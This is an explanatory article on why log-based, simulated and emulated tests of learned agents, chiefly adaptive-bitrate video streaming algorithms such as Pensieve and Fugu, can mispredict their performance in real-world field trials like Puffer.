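# Why offline and emulated tests of learned agents fail to predict deployment

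## Learned agents, logs, emulators and field trials

A learned agent is a program that has learned, from data or by trial and error, to make a series of decisions, each of which can affect what happens next. Some choose the compression level of streamed video, some steer cars or robot arms, and some, built on language models, handle customers' requests. Developers usually test an agent somewhere cheap and safe before anyone relies on it. An offline evaluation is any test that uses stored data and doesn't let the agent affect a live system or person. The agents that perform best offline do not always perform best in deployment, partly because an agent's decisions can change the situations it faces next.

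The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) explain it for a video player in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed.

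### Why a fixed test set does not settle an agent's score

An image classifier's output doesn't affect which image it receives next, so its error rate on a held-out test set should be about the same as its error rate on similar images later. But an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so two agents that start from the same place soon face different inputs, and no single stored set of inputs is the right test for both.

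Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify how errors can compound when a program imitates an expert. Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Over T independent predictions, it would make about Tε mistakes. As an agent acting for T steps, it can make up to T²ε, because an error at any step may lead to a situation the expert never met, and every later step may then go wrong too. If ε is 1% and T is 20, the expected number of mistakes is 0.2 for independent predictions and up to 4 for the agent.

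This is a worst case. If the error rate is measured in the situations the agent itself reaches, and the agent can recover from a mistake in a few steps, the extra loss grows roughly in proportion to T. Video streaming is probably one of the more forgiving cases, since a player can refill its buffer after running low.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained many steering programs and ran them in CARLA, a driving simulator. Programs with identical prediction error on recorded driving could differ dramatically in how well they drove in the simulator. Two programs can have the same average error even if one makes small errors to both left and right, so the car wobbles slightly around its path, while the other errs in the same direction for long enough to crash.

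### Adaptive bitrate streaming, one viewer at a time

Adaptive bitrate (ABR) streaming is a simpler decision problem, and researchers have taken the same agents from simulators all the way to real viewers. A video service cannot know how fast a viewer's connection will be ten seconds from now, so it cuts the video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk in several versions, from small and blurry to large and sharp. The ABR algorithm picks which version of each chunk the viewer gets. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes Puffer, a free television site that Stanford researchers built as an experiment. Puffer used chunks of 2.002 seconds in ten versions, from about 200 to about 5,500 kilobits per second (kbps).

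Chunks that have arrived wait in the playback buffer, which engineers measure in seconds of video. Playing drains the buffer at one second per second. Each finished download adds one chunk's length. If the buffer runs dry, the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives, and that freeze is a stall. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, write the rule, leaving aside the case of a full buffer, as

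new buffer = max(0, old buffer − chunk size ÷ throughput) + chunk length,

where throughput is the speed the download actually achieved.

In this example, a viewer on a train has 12 seconds of video in the buffer. Each chunk lasts 4 seconds and is available at 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 or 4,300 kbps, the bitrates in Mao and colleagues' tests. The policy is a simplified version of the buffer-based rule in *Using the Buffer to Avoid Rebuffers* (2014), a study at Netflix. It chooses a bitrate from the buffer level alone. It picks the lowest bitrate when the buffer holds 5 seconds or less, and the highest when it holds 15 or more. Between those levels, the maximum permitted bitrate rises linearly with the buffer, and the policy picks the highest available bitrate within that limit. The throughputs in this example are invented.

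| Decision | Buffer before | Version chosen | Throughput | Download time | Stall | Buffer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 s | 2,850 kbps | 3.8 Mbps | 3.0 s | none | 13.0 s |
| 2 | 13.0 s | 2,850 kbps | 1.0 Mbps | 11.4 s | none | 5.6 s |
| 3 | 5.6 s | 300 kbps | 1.0 Mbps | 1.2 s | none | 8.4 s |
| 4 | 8.4 s | 1,200 kbps | 0.4 Mbps | 12.0 s | 3.6 s | 4.0 s |

The second decision is the most harmful because the connection slows just after the policy requests a large chunk, and the buffer falls by more than half. A more cautious agent might have requested the 1,200 kbps version instead. That download would have taken 4.8 seconds, and the agent would have reached the third decision with 12.2 seconds of video in the buffer rather than 5.6. It would also have reached it 6.6 seconds sooner, when the train was elsewhere and the signal may have been different. The first agent's record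 contains neither that buffer level nor a download that began at that moment.

Two measures describe how such a session went. The stall ratio is the time the video is frozen divided by total watch time, here 3.6 seconds out of 27.6, or 13%, which is very poor. SSIM measures picture quality relative to the original video, and when it is expressed in decibels, higher is better. Either measure is easy to game on its own. For example, an agent that always requests the blurriest version will rarely stall.

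Designers therefore often use a single score that adds up quality and subtracts penalties for stalls and for abrupt changes of quality. In one of Mao and colleagues' scores, quality is the bitrate in megabits per second, and each frozen second subtracts 4.3. The train passenger's four chunks score 7.2 for quality, minus 15.5 for the stall and about 3.5 for changes of quality, for a total of about −11.7. On this scale, one frozen second cancels one 4-second chunk at the top bitrate. Yan and colleagues gave several of their algorithms a score that penalizes stalls more heavily, measuring quality in decibels of SSIM and subtracting 100 per frozen second. At a typical quality of about 16 decibels, one frozen second cancels about six 2-second chunks. An agent can win under one of these scores and lose under the other without any change in its behaviour, so a claim that one agent is "better" should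 state the measure used.

### The ladder of tests

Tests of an agent form a rough ladder. Higher rungs make more of the world real, and they generally cost more.

A log records what an earlier policy or person observed and did. To score an agent on a log, the tester feeds the agent each recorded observation and compares its answer with the recorded action. The observations are real, but the tester assumes that matching the recorded actions means performing well, and that the agent would have met the same situations had it been acting.

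That assumption does badly in driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) applied two log-based error measures, which Codevilla's group had designed to track driving quality, to 82 driving models. Their correlations with a score for completed routes and traffic infractions were 0.22 and 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. The models drove in the CARLA simulator, so these figures cover only the step from logs to simulation, not the further step to real roads.

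**Trace replay in a simulator.** A simulator uses a model to compute how the environment behaves. A trace is a recording of how a system behaved over time, such as the throughput of one connection. Trace replay feeds that recording to a new policy as if the system would have behaved the same way under that policy. Mao and colleagues trained their agent, Pensieve, this way. For each chunk of video, their simulator calculates the download time from the chunk's bitrate and the trace, drains the buffer by that time, records any stall and adds the new chunk. It can simulate 100 hours of video in 10 minutes.

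In replay, the agent's choices affect the buffer, and the throughputs are real recordings, but the player and the network's response are modelled. Replay also makes the exogenous trace assumption, which is that the tested policy's actions would not have changed the recorded trace. Mao and colleagues found a case where this assumption fails. When a full buffer makes the player pause, TCP, the protocol that paces the download, may start slowly again afterwards. On a steady 6 Mbps link, this gave players that fetched small chunks less throughput than players that fetched large ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers switched off the slow restart at their server. If a server leaves it on, their simulator would overestimate the performance of policies that request small chunks.

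Even so, simulators can predict real performance much better than logs do. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), cites a comparison with real robots across six saved versions of control programs and three kinds of task. Error on recorded actions correlated with real success at 0.308, while success in a simulator built to resemble the real scene correlated at 0.924. The lower figure is based on only 25 recorded demonstrations, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

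An emulator runs the real software over an artificial network. *A Novel Play-out Algorithm for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2015) recommends emulation as a middle ground that runs real video applications but keeps most of a simulator's repeatability. In Pensieve's emulated tests, a Chrome browser fetched video from a real web server through Mahimahi, a tool that varied the link's capacity to match a trace and set an 80-millisecond round-trip time. *ReForge* (2026), a system in which a language model revises ABR algorithms, also moves from a simulator to an emulator, where an ordinary web video player downloads real segments through a program that limits the speed to that of a trace.

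An emulator test uses a real browser, server and TCP, including any slow restarts. The link is still artificial, often with a fixed delay and no competing traffic, and there are no human viewers. Tests also run in real time. However, every agent can be tested under the same conditions, so none benefits from an easier network. Repeating the tests reduces random error further but does not correct for a badly chosen set of traces.

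**A small live test.** This test also uses a real network. Mao and colleagues ran Pensieve and two rivals on a cellular network, a coffee shop's public Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston. One laptop loaded a 193-second video ten times per algorithm on each network, in random order, for a total of 90 loads and just under five hours of playback. The tester must assume that three connections and one laptop resemble the service's customers, and that the result would be the same with viewers who can stop watching. This is perhaps the easiest kind of test to overrate, because it looks like deployment but reproduces only a few of its conditions.

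**A randomized field trial.** In a randomized field trial, real users or systems are assigned at random to competing versions. Each version, together with the users or systems assigned to it, is called an arm. Puffer randomly assigned viewing sessions to ABR algorithms, using real viewers, networks and devices, and viewers did not know which algorithm they had. Because assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is evidence that the algorithms caused it. The trial still assumes that one arm does not disturb another and that its people and networks resemble those the agent will serve later. The drawbacks are that Puffer's main comparison took about eight months and gave some real viewers the worse algorithm.

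### Three strengths of prediction

People who say that a test "predicts deployment" may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that the test predicts a level, such as the agent stalling 0.15% of the time. A weaker claim is that it predicts the size of a difference, such as agent B stalling 0.05 percentage points less than agent A. The weakest is that it predicts only the order, with B stalling less than A. An example with invented numbers shows how a weaker claim can hold when a stronger one fails.

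| | Agent A stalls | Agent B stalls | Level | Difference | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 0.20% | 0.15% | | | |
| Simulator X | 0.30% | 0.25% | wrong | right | right |
| Simulator Y | 0.40% | 0.30% | wrong | wrong | right |
| Simulator Z | 0.18% | 0.19% | nearly right | wrong | wrong |

Simulator X adds the same error to both agents' results, so the difference between them is still correct. Simulator Y doubles both results, which doubles the gap in percentage points but preserves B's relative advantage of 25%. Anyone who reports a difference should therefore say whether it is absolute or relative. Simulator Z gives the most accurate results for the individual agents but ranks the two in the wrong order.

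Perfect predictions of level would also put policies in the right order, as *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, but good predictions may not. If each predicted level may be off by as much as e, the difference between two may be off by 2e, so their order is guaranteed to be right only when the true gap is larger than 2e. The paper measures errors in level by absolute error and errors in order by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of many policies with the true one. It also uses regret@k, the gap in true performance between the best policy of all and the best among the k that the test ranked highest, which counts a ranking mistake only by the true performance it loses.

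How strong a prediction a tester needs depends on the decision. To choose between two finished agents, the tester only needs to know which is better. If the better agent needs more computing power, the tester also needs to know how much better it is. Deciding whether to deploy an agent at all requires an estimate of how well it will perform, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an absolute measure may still be necessary to judge a deployment's cost and danger. Published correlations do not provide that measure. The robot simulator's correlation of 0.924 would not change if every success rate it produced were halved.

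A test can fail even to rank algorithms correctly. Alomar and colleagues retuned an existing ABR algorithm and compared it with a buffer-based one. Standard trace replay predicted that the retuned algorithm would stall 1.34 times as much as the buffer-based one, but on Puffer it stalled 0.7 times as much.

What a win in one test implies about the next, more realistic test depends on which of the first test's assumptions the next one replaces with real conditions. It also depends on whether the claim is about an agent's absolute performance, the gap between agents or their ranking. Pensieve is a good example. After training in a simulator, it matched or beat the best existing algorithms in emulation and beat them on all three live networks, with average gains of 12% to 25% reported by its designers. Its next step up in realism was the Puffer field trial.

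## What happened when emulator winners met real viewers

Pensieve chooses bitrates entirely with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Before each request, the network receives the throughputs and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of every available version of the next chunk, the buffer level, the previous bitrate and the number of chunks left in the video. It outputs a probability for each bitrate. Mao and colleagues gave it no rules about streaming. It began by trying out bitrates in their simulator, and training made the choices that went well more likely.

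It is hard to tell which choices went well, because a greedy request may not cause a stall until several chunks later. A second network, the critic, therefore learns to estimate the total reward that Pensieve can expect from a given state onwards. After each chunk, the training program computes the action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic expected:

advantage = reward + 0.99 × V(next state) − V(current state)

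Here V is the critic's estimate, and the factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the critic expects a total of 10. Pensieve requests another chunk at 2,850 kbps and the picture freezes for one second, so the chunk earns 2.85 − 4.3 = −1.45. If the critic expects 9 from the new state, the advantage is −1.45 + 8.91 − 10 = −2.54. The program then adjusts the network:

θ ← θ + α Σ ∇θ log πθ(s, a) · A(s, a)

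θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, πθ(s, a) for the probability of action a in state s, A for the advantage and α for a small step size. The term ∇θ log πθ(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. A negative advantage reverses that direction, so Pensieve becomes less likely to make the same request in a similar state. An extra term, strongest early in training, encourages varied choices. Training took about four hours.

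The traces came from broadband measurements published by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and from recordings by 3G devices on buses and trains in Norway. Mao and colleagues kept only traces with an average throughput below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps, because the choice of bitrate is trivial on very fast or very slow connections. They trained on 80% of the traces and tested on the rest.

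On the emulated broadband traces, Pensieve's average score was 15.5% above its closest rival's when the score measured quality by bitrate, 18.9% above when higher bitrates earned diminishing credit, and 24.6% above when the score strongly favoured high definition. Across all traces and scores, Pensieve came within 9.6% to 14.3% of a planner that knew future throughput, which no real algorithm can know. A version trained only on artificial traces still beat the same rival on the real recordings, which suggested that Pensieve would cope with unfamiliar networks.

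However, nearly all of this evidence came from one 193-second video. Mao and colleagues also trained a version that could handle many videos. It scored within 3.2% of the specialized one, but they tested it on that same video.

### Five algorithms on Puffer

Puffer receives its six television channels through an antenna. Yan and colleagues recruited viewers with Google and Reddit advertisements, and paid some through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The ABR algorithm ran on Puffer's server, so the team could install any algorithm without changing the player in the viewer's browser. A session was one visit to the player. Changing channels started a new stream but kept the same algorithm.

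BBA, the buffer-based approach from the train example, was the simplest of the five algorithms and did not forecast network conditions. On Puffer, it used the buffer level to set a maximum chunk size, then requested the version with the highest SSIM within that limit.

MPC-HM does forecast download speed, using the harmonic mean (HM) of the last five throughputs. This mean gives slow downloads more weight than an ordinary average does, so four downloads at 4 Mbps and one at 1 Mbps produce a forecast of 2.5 Mbps rather than 3.4. MPC-HM then chooses versions by model predictive control (MPC), a planning method from control engineering. It uses the forecast as the speed of the coming downloads, finds the best sequence of versions for the next five chunks, requests only the first, and plans again from the new situation. RobustMPC-HM works the same way but lowers its forecast according to its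 largest recent error. It is the Puffer version of the rival that came closest to Pensieve in emulation.

Pensieve and Fugu were the two learned algorithms. Fugu, which Yan's team designed, keeps MPC-HM's planner and replaces its forecast with a neural network.

The primary analysis covers about eight months of 2019. Each algorithm received between 47,800 and 50,000 sessions. Across all algorithms, these sessions contained 1.47 million streams. The team dropped about 830,000 of those streams, nearly all because they had played for less than four seconds. Dropping data after randomization can bias a trial if one algorithm loses more than another, but every algorithm lost 56% or 57% of its streams. That left 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video.

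### What the viewers got

| Algorithm | Mean time on the player | Stall ratio | Mean SSIM | Change in SSIM between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC-HM | 31.0 min | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Fugu | 33.6 min | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Pensieve | 31.6 min | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| BBA | 32.1 min | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| MPC-HM | 30.8 min | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |

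On Puffer, Pensieve lost to BBA only on picture quality, which was 0.30 dB lower. It stalled slightly less than BBA, but that difference could easily be chance, because the 95% margins on each stall ratio were at least ±13%. RobustMPC-HM stalled much less than BBA but had the worst picture quality of all. MPC-HM had slightly better picture quality than BBA but stalled more. Only Fugu beat BBA on both measures, with about a third less stalling and 0.08 dB higher quality.

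BBA did not beat any of the other three on both measures either, so the simple rule did not win outright. Years of more sophisticated work had produced algorithms that traded off stalls and quality differently, whereas the published tests had indicated a clear improvement.

The ranking also depends on how the score is defined. Fugu and the two MPC algorithms are designed to maximize a score that takes each chunk's SSIM, then subtracts the change in SSIM from the previous chunk and 100 for every second the video is frozen. BBA's stalls lower its score by about 0.4 dB per chunk. A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives 15.6 for Fugu, 15.4 for MPC-HM, 15.1 for BBA, 14.9 for Pensieve and 14.8 for RobustMPC-HM. MPC-HM scores higher than BBA because its quality is steadier, and BBA is not designed to keep quality steady. Without the penalty for changes in quality, the two are level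 at about 16.2. Pensieve scores below BBA with or without that penalty.

These differences are small for an average viewer. BBA's viewers lost about 6.8 seconds per hour to stalls, Pensieve's 6.1 and Fugu's 4.7. But only 4% of streams had any stalls, and connections averaging less than 6 Mbps accounted for 83% of stalls and 14% of viewing time. Mao and colleagues had tested Pensieve on connections in this range. The Puffer averages largely describe viewers with faster connections, for whom almost any sensible algorithm would work well enough.

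Yan (2020), in *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, judges that viewers would be unlikely to notice the difference in picture quality between Fugu and RobustMPC-HM in any single chunk, even though it is the largest difference in the table.

Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5% to 9% longer on average than those assigned to the others. This may be the most valuable result for a streaming company, but the team could not explain it. The whole difference came from sessions longer than three hours, which made up about 4% of the total. Stalls alone can't be the reason, because RobustMPC-HM's viewers had the fewest stalls and some of the shortest sessions. Yan suggests that steady video quality may matter.

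### The same algorithms in emulation

Puffer's results could have differed from the published ones because the team had implemented the algorithms differently. Yan and colleagues checked this by building an emulation similar to the one Mao's team had used for Pensieve. They ran Puffer's server and connected Chrome browsers to it through Mahimahi, with a fixed 40-millisecond delay and a link whose capacity followed the FCC traces. Each browser used one algorithm and repeatedly played the same ten-minute NBC clip, over more than 15 hours of traces.

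In emulation, almost every algorithm lay on a single frontier, where fewer stalls meant lower picture quality. Pensieve was at one end, with the fewest stalls, and MPC-HM was at the other, with the highest quality. An operator who mainly wanted to avoid stalls would have chosen Pensieve.

With real viewers, that service would have done better using RobustMPC-HM or Fugu. The live order from fewest stalls to most was RobustMPC-HM, Fugu, Pensieve, BBA, MPC-HM. The order from best pictures to worst was Fugu, MPC-HM, BBA, Pensieve, RobustMPC-HM. The emulator correctly placed MPC-HM's pictures near the top, and they were only 0.03 dB behind Fugu's. But Pensieve fell from first to third on stalls, and the schemes no longer lay on a single frontier, since Fugu beat MPC-HM, BBA and Pensieve on both measures.

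The levels in emulation were also too low. No algorithm averaged more than about 15 dB there, while all five averaged more than 16 dB in the primary trial. This is at least partly because the FCC connections and Puffer's viewers had markedly different throughputs.

Both tests ran Puffer's server, so differences in code are unlikely to explain why the ranking changed. But the comparison doesn't show which feature missing from the emulator was responsible. Besides the usual simplifications of an emulator, this one used different connections and a single clip, and any of these might have favoured one algorithm over another.

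### How Fugu works

When an ABR algorithm chooses among versions of the next chunk, it already has each version's size and picture quality, as well as the current buffer level. Yan and colleagues describe the download time as the only uncertainty. Fugu uses machine learning only to predict that time.

Fugu's predictor uses the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the proposed chunk, and TCP statistics about the connection, such as the round-trip time and the amount of data in transit. The proposed chunk's size matters because larger chunks often download at a different throughput from smaller ones, as in the slow-restart case. The TCP statistics are available as soon as the connection opens, before any video has arrived, so Fugu can start a session at a higher quality than the others.

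The predictor outputs probabilities for 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to 9.75 seconds or more. An invented example shows why a single best guess would be worse. Suppose the buffer holds 2 seconds of video. A sharp version of the next chunk is worth 17 dB, and it has a 95% chance of arriving in 1 second and a 5% chance of taking 2.5 seconds. A blurrier version is worth 15 dB and will certainly arrive in time. The sharp version's expected stall is 5% of half a second, or 0.025 seconds. At a penalty of 100 dB per second of stall, that lowers its expected score to 14.5, so the blurrier version is the better choice. If the predictor gave only the most likely time, the predicted stall would be zero and the sharp version would score higher.

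The planner does this calculation for the next five chunks, or about ten seconds of video. Its rule is

best value now = max over versions of Σ P(download time) × (score of this chunk + best value afterwards),

where the sum runs over the possible download times, and "best value afterwards" depends on how much buffer each of them would leave. Like MPC-HM, Fugu then sends one chunk and plans again, so an error in a forecast has little time to accumulate.

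Yan and colleagues trained the predictor in situ, on data from the same live system in which the agent will run. Every chunk that Puffer sent, under any of the algorithms, provided an example consisting of the state of the connection, the size of the chunk and the time it took to send. No simulator was necessary, because the true time for each chunk was known within seconds. Pensieve cannot learn from such records in the same way, because it has to discover what a different bitrate would have led to, which the records do not show.

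The most informative comparison in the trial is probably Fugu against MPC-HM, because they share a planner and a target score and differ only in the forecast. Fugu's learned forecast cut the stall ratio from 0.22% to 0.13% with no loss of quality. This improvement is also a reason not to read Puffer as a defeat for machine learning in general. Yan classes Fugu as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its environment behaves and plans with that knowledge. Pensieve is classed as model-free because it learns what to do directly from rewards.

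On live traffic, a version of Fugu that used a single best guess for the download time had a stall ratio five times that of the full version, and one that replaced the neural network with a linear formula had a ratio 2.5 times as high as the full version's. The first figure is based on only 39 days of video, so it is imprecise, but an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The training data mattered at least as much as the algorithm's design. Yan's team trained another copy of Fugu in the emulator and included it in a live comparison from January to April 2019. It performed far worse than every other algorithm, and the team called the result "horrible". This is perhaps the study's strongest evidence that success in an emulator may not carry over to real viewers, since the two copies of Fugu differed only in their training data.

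Fugu had an advantage in this trial because its designers ran it, its training data came from Puffer's own viewers, and the trial measured quality with SSIM, which Fugu is designed to maximize. Random assignment and blinding protect against many biases but don't remove this advantage. It is less of a problem in the comparison with MPC-HM, which was also designed to maximize SSIM. A service that can train on its own traffic would also benefit from matching training data, so for that service this part of the advantage is a real benefit of using Fugu.

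### The case for Pensieve

Pensieve had several handicaps on Puffer, most of which Yan and colleagues acknowledged. It optimized for bitrate, while the trial measured SSIM. The two are related, but a static studio shot can look excellent at a bitrate that would blur a football match. The other four algorithms received the SSIM of every version of the upcoming chunks and could use more data where it improved the picture most. The team could not adapt Pensieve to use this information, and a version that did might well have performed better.

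The difference in targets probably explains much of Pensieve's deficit in picture quality, but Pensieve also delivered a lower average bitrate than BBA. The bitrate score subtracts 4.3 per frozen second, so Pensieve's smaller stall ratio adds only the equivalent of about 0.002 Mbps per chunk. Unless BBA's lead in bitrate was tiny, Pensieve could have scored higher only by changing bitrate less.

Yan's team also had to use the multi-video version of Pensieve on Puffer, though there was little published evidence for that version. Live television has no fixed end, so the team changed the code so that Pensieve didn't require one. Mao's group advised on the deployment and recommended longer training. Yan's team trained six versions, tried them by hand on a few real networks and deployed the best. This was a serious attempt to test Pensieve fairly, but much more effort went into Fugu.

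Buffer size may also have mattered. In Mao and colleagues' emulation, the player could store 60 seconds of video, and Pensieve avoided stalls largely by building up a reserve. Puffer allowed at most 15 seconds, which limited the reserve Pensieve could build.

These handicaps are a less convincing explanation for why the ranking changed between the two tests. Yan's emulation ran Puffer's server, so Pensieve presumably faced the same buffer limit and lack of SSIM data there, yet it still had the fewest stalls. Something about the real connections or viewing must have hurt it relative to RobustMPC-HM and Fugu. Unfamiliar throughputs could be the cause, but a version the team retrained on traces from Puffer was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

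Yan and colleagues say Pensieve could still be useful, especially for similar, pre-recorded videos on a familiar set of networks. Its designers had tested it in conditions close to these.

### A similar agent at Facebook

Pensieve's lead designer had meanwhile tried a related agent, ABRL, on a much larger service. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team trained ABRL in a simulator much like Pensieve's and compared it with Facebook's existing hand-designed algorithm in a week-long trial covering more than 30 million web video sessions.

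ABRL raised the average bitrate by 1.6%, and the gain was clear on every day of the week. Viewers watched 0.2% longer. The measured stall rate fell by 0.4%, but the trial doesn't establish that ABRL reduced stalls. Yan and colleagues read the result as no detectable change because it was within the statistical noise. On connections slower than 500 kbps, the gains were larger, with 5.9% more bitrate and 2.4% fewer stalls.

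So a simulator-trained agent can beat an established algorithm with real viewers. ABRL's gains are far below Pensieve's 12% to 25%, but the figures are not directly comparable because Pensieve's are for a combined score and ABRL's are for separate measures. ABRL was also compared with a different algorithm, which Facebook's engineers had tuned for their own service, and most of the viewers had good desktop or laptop connections, which left little to improve.

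ABRL also had advantages that Pensieve lacked on Puffer. Its simulator used more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's own video sessions. Its designers searched for score weights that would produce higher quality without many more stalls than the existing algorithm, rather than fixing the weights in advance. They then deployed policies from the region of the search that had reduced stalls the most.

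The policy that reached viewers was not a neural network at all. The team noticed that the trained network's choices followed nearly straight lines, and replaced it with a formula:

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer level + c

The player picks the highest available bitrate below the target. In simulation, this simplification raised the average stall rate by 0.8%, but engineers could read the rule and check it before release. Training a formula of this kind directly, however, produced a policy worse than Facebook's existing one. Reinforcement learning was useful here for finding a simple rule, so the contrast between simple and learned algorithms is less sharp than the Puffer results alone suggest.

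Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator still differed from real streaming, and the trial's results show one difference. Each simulated session ended when the recorded viewer had stopped watching, regardless of what the new policy had done. But ABRL's real viewers watched slightly longer, so the recorded viewing times were not quite right for the policy being simulated.

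## Checking whether logged data can answer the question

Like viewing times, the download times in a log depend on an earlier policy's decisions. Puffer's log records the download time of the version the algorithm chose, but not of the nine others it could have chosen.

The outcomes in a log aren't a fair sample either, because an agent's choices depend on the conditions it faces. Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro (2020) give a small example in *Pitfalls of data-driven networking*. A connection runs at either 1 or 2 MB per second, and the algorithm requests a 1 MB chunk at the slower speed and a 2 MB chunk at the faster one. Every download takes one second, so someone with only the log might conclude that chunk size doesn't affect download time. But a 2 MB chunk would take two seconds at the slower speed. The connection's speed is a confounder, meaning it influences both the choice of chunk size and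 the download time.

In this example, a tester could recover the speed by dividing each chunk's size by its download time. Trace replay calculates speed the same way for real connections, where the result is less reliable.

### What trace replay assumes

Replay applies the usual buffer rule to each chunk:

b(t+1) = max(0, b(t) − s(t)/c(t)) + T

Here b(t) is the buffer level in seconds before chunk t downloads, s(t) is the size of the chunk that the new policy requests, c(t) is the logged throughput for chunk t, and T is the playing time of one chunk.

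Dividing the new policy's chunk size by the throughput measured under the old policy gives the right download time only under the exogenous trace assumption, which is that c(t) would have been the same whatever size the player requested.

The player can usually influence a connection's throughput, even though it may not be able to influence the capacity. Suppose a path has a capacity of 6 Mbps and every download loses half a second getting up to speed. A chunk of s megabits (Mbit) then takes 0.5 + s/6 seconds to download. Each chunk plays for 2 seconds.

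| Chunk in the log | Throughput in the log | Chunk in the replay | Time in the replay | True time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit (0.67 s) | 1.5 Mbps | 8 Mbit | 5.3 s | 1.8 s |
| 8 Mbit (1.8 s) | 4.4 Mbps | 1 Mbit | 0.23 s | 0.67 s |

In the first row, the log comes from a cautious policy, and the tester wants to know how a greedier one would do. With 4 seconds in the buffer, replay predicts a stall of 1.3 seconds on the first large chunk and 3.3 seconds on each one after that. On the true path, each large chunk arrives in less time than it takes to play, so there are no stalls. The greedier policy might also respond to the false shortage by requesting smaller chunks, in which case the simulation would get its behaviour wrong too.

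The second row has the opposite error. A policy that switches to small chunks when only half a second of video remains would avoid a stall in replay, but in reality the picture would freeze for 0.17 seconds. Replay therefore underestimates policies that request larger chunks than the old policy did and overestimates policies that request smaller ones. No single correction factor can fix this, because the direction of the error depends on which policy made the log.

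Losing half a second is plausible on a long path. Alomar and colleagues built an artificial network in which TCP starts each chunk with two packets and doubles its speed every round trip until it reaches capacity. A rough calculation with that model gives about half a second on a 6 Mbps path with a round trip of 135 milliseconds. Real connections often keep some of their speed between chunks, so the loss varies. For *Veritas*, Bothra, Gao and colleagues (2022) sent files of different sizes over an emulated link with a constant capacity of 18 Mbps. Small files had much lower throughput than large ones, and the throughput of medium-sized files depended on how long the connection had been idle beforehand.

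Replay can greatly overestimate stalls. Bothra and colleagues recorded emulated sessions and used replay to predict stalls if the service offered higher video qualities. The median predicted stall ratio was about 6.7%, while the true ratio was close to zero for most traces.

An agent trained by replay can inherit the bias. In their artificial network, Alomar and colleagues trained policies by replaying traces from a cautious algorithm. On paths with long round trips, these policies delivered about 200 kbps less video than policies trained directly in the network, because replay had made high bitrates look riskier than they were.

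### The same bias in Puffer's records

Alomar and colleagues also looked for the bias in Puffer's public data from July 2020 to June 2021. They used slow streams, with delivery rates below 6 Mbps, for a total of more than 56 million chunks from over 230,000 sessions. Puffer was then randomly assigning sessions to five algorithms: BBA, two versions of Fugu, and two variants of BOLA, called BOLA1 and BOLA2.

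Because assignment was random, the connections in each arm should have had about the same range of capacities. If the exogenous trace assumption held, throughput should have matched across arms as well, but it clearly differed between BBA and BOLA2. Anyone with logs from a randomized trial can make this comparison before building a simulator.

The team then set aside BBA's records and tried to predict them. They replayed the traces from BOLA2's viewers with BBA making the choices, and compared the resulting buffer levels with those of viewers who actually had BBA. No one can check an individual replayed session, because no viewer watched the same moment under both algorithms. But the two groups of viewers had similar connections, so the overall spread of buffer levels should have matched. Instead, the predicted levels looked more like BOLA2's than BBA's.

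The buffer equation might have been too crude, so the team also trained a neural network on the logs, again leaving out BBA's. The network learned to predict each chunk's download time and the next buffer level from the current buffer level and the chunk's size and throughput. The buffer levels it predicted for BBA also looked like BOLA2's.

The network failed because it learned the replay rule, which predicts download time by dividing the chunk's size by the throughput. This rule fits the logs very well because the throughput and download time in every training example belong to the same chunk. To do better, the network would need examples of the throughput that two different chunk sizes achieve at the same moment on the same path. No log contains those, so more data of the same kind would not help.

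Fugu's predictor avoids this problem because it receives the throughput of earlier chunks, not of the chunk it is predicting. It can still suffer from confounding. Bothra and colleagues trained a predictor of this type on emulated sessions in which MPC chose the bitrates. Half the sessions ran on connections of at most 0.3 Mbps and half on connections of 9 to 10 Mbps, and MPC tended to request large chunks on the fast connections. The predictor greatly underestimated the download time of large chunks on slow connections, although it did well for small chunks.

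In a broader test with randomly chosen bitrates, the predictor's estimates were too low by 5.8 seconds for 10% of chunks and by 35 seconds in the worst case. This is a fair criticism of how Fugu learns, since Fugu must predict a time for every version it might send. The problem is probably less serious for Fugu on Puffer, where it learned from several algorithms' choices and performed well with real viewers.

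### Using randomization to find the hidden conditions

CausalSim, the method that Alomar and colleagues propose, treats the conditions behind the throughput as fixed, rather than the throughput itself. Its model is

m = F(a, u)

where m is the throughput of a chunk, a is the action (the version that the algorithm chose) and u stands for the hidden conditions on the path at that moment, such as the capacity of its slowest link and the number of competing downloads. The function F turns the action and the conditions into a throughput. The model assumes that the agent's actions don't change u. This is a weaker assumption than replay's, because a player can affect its own throughput without affecting the capacity of the link.

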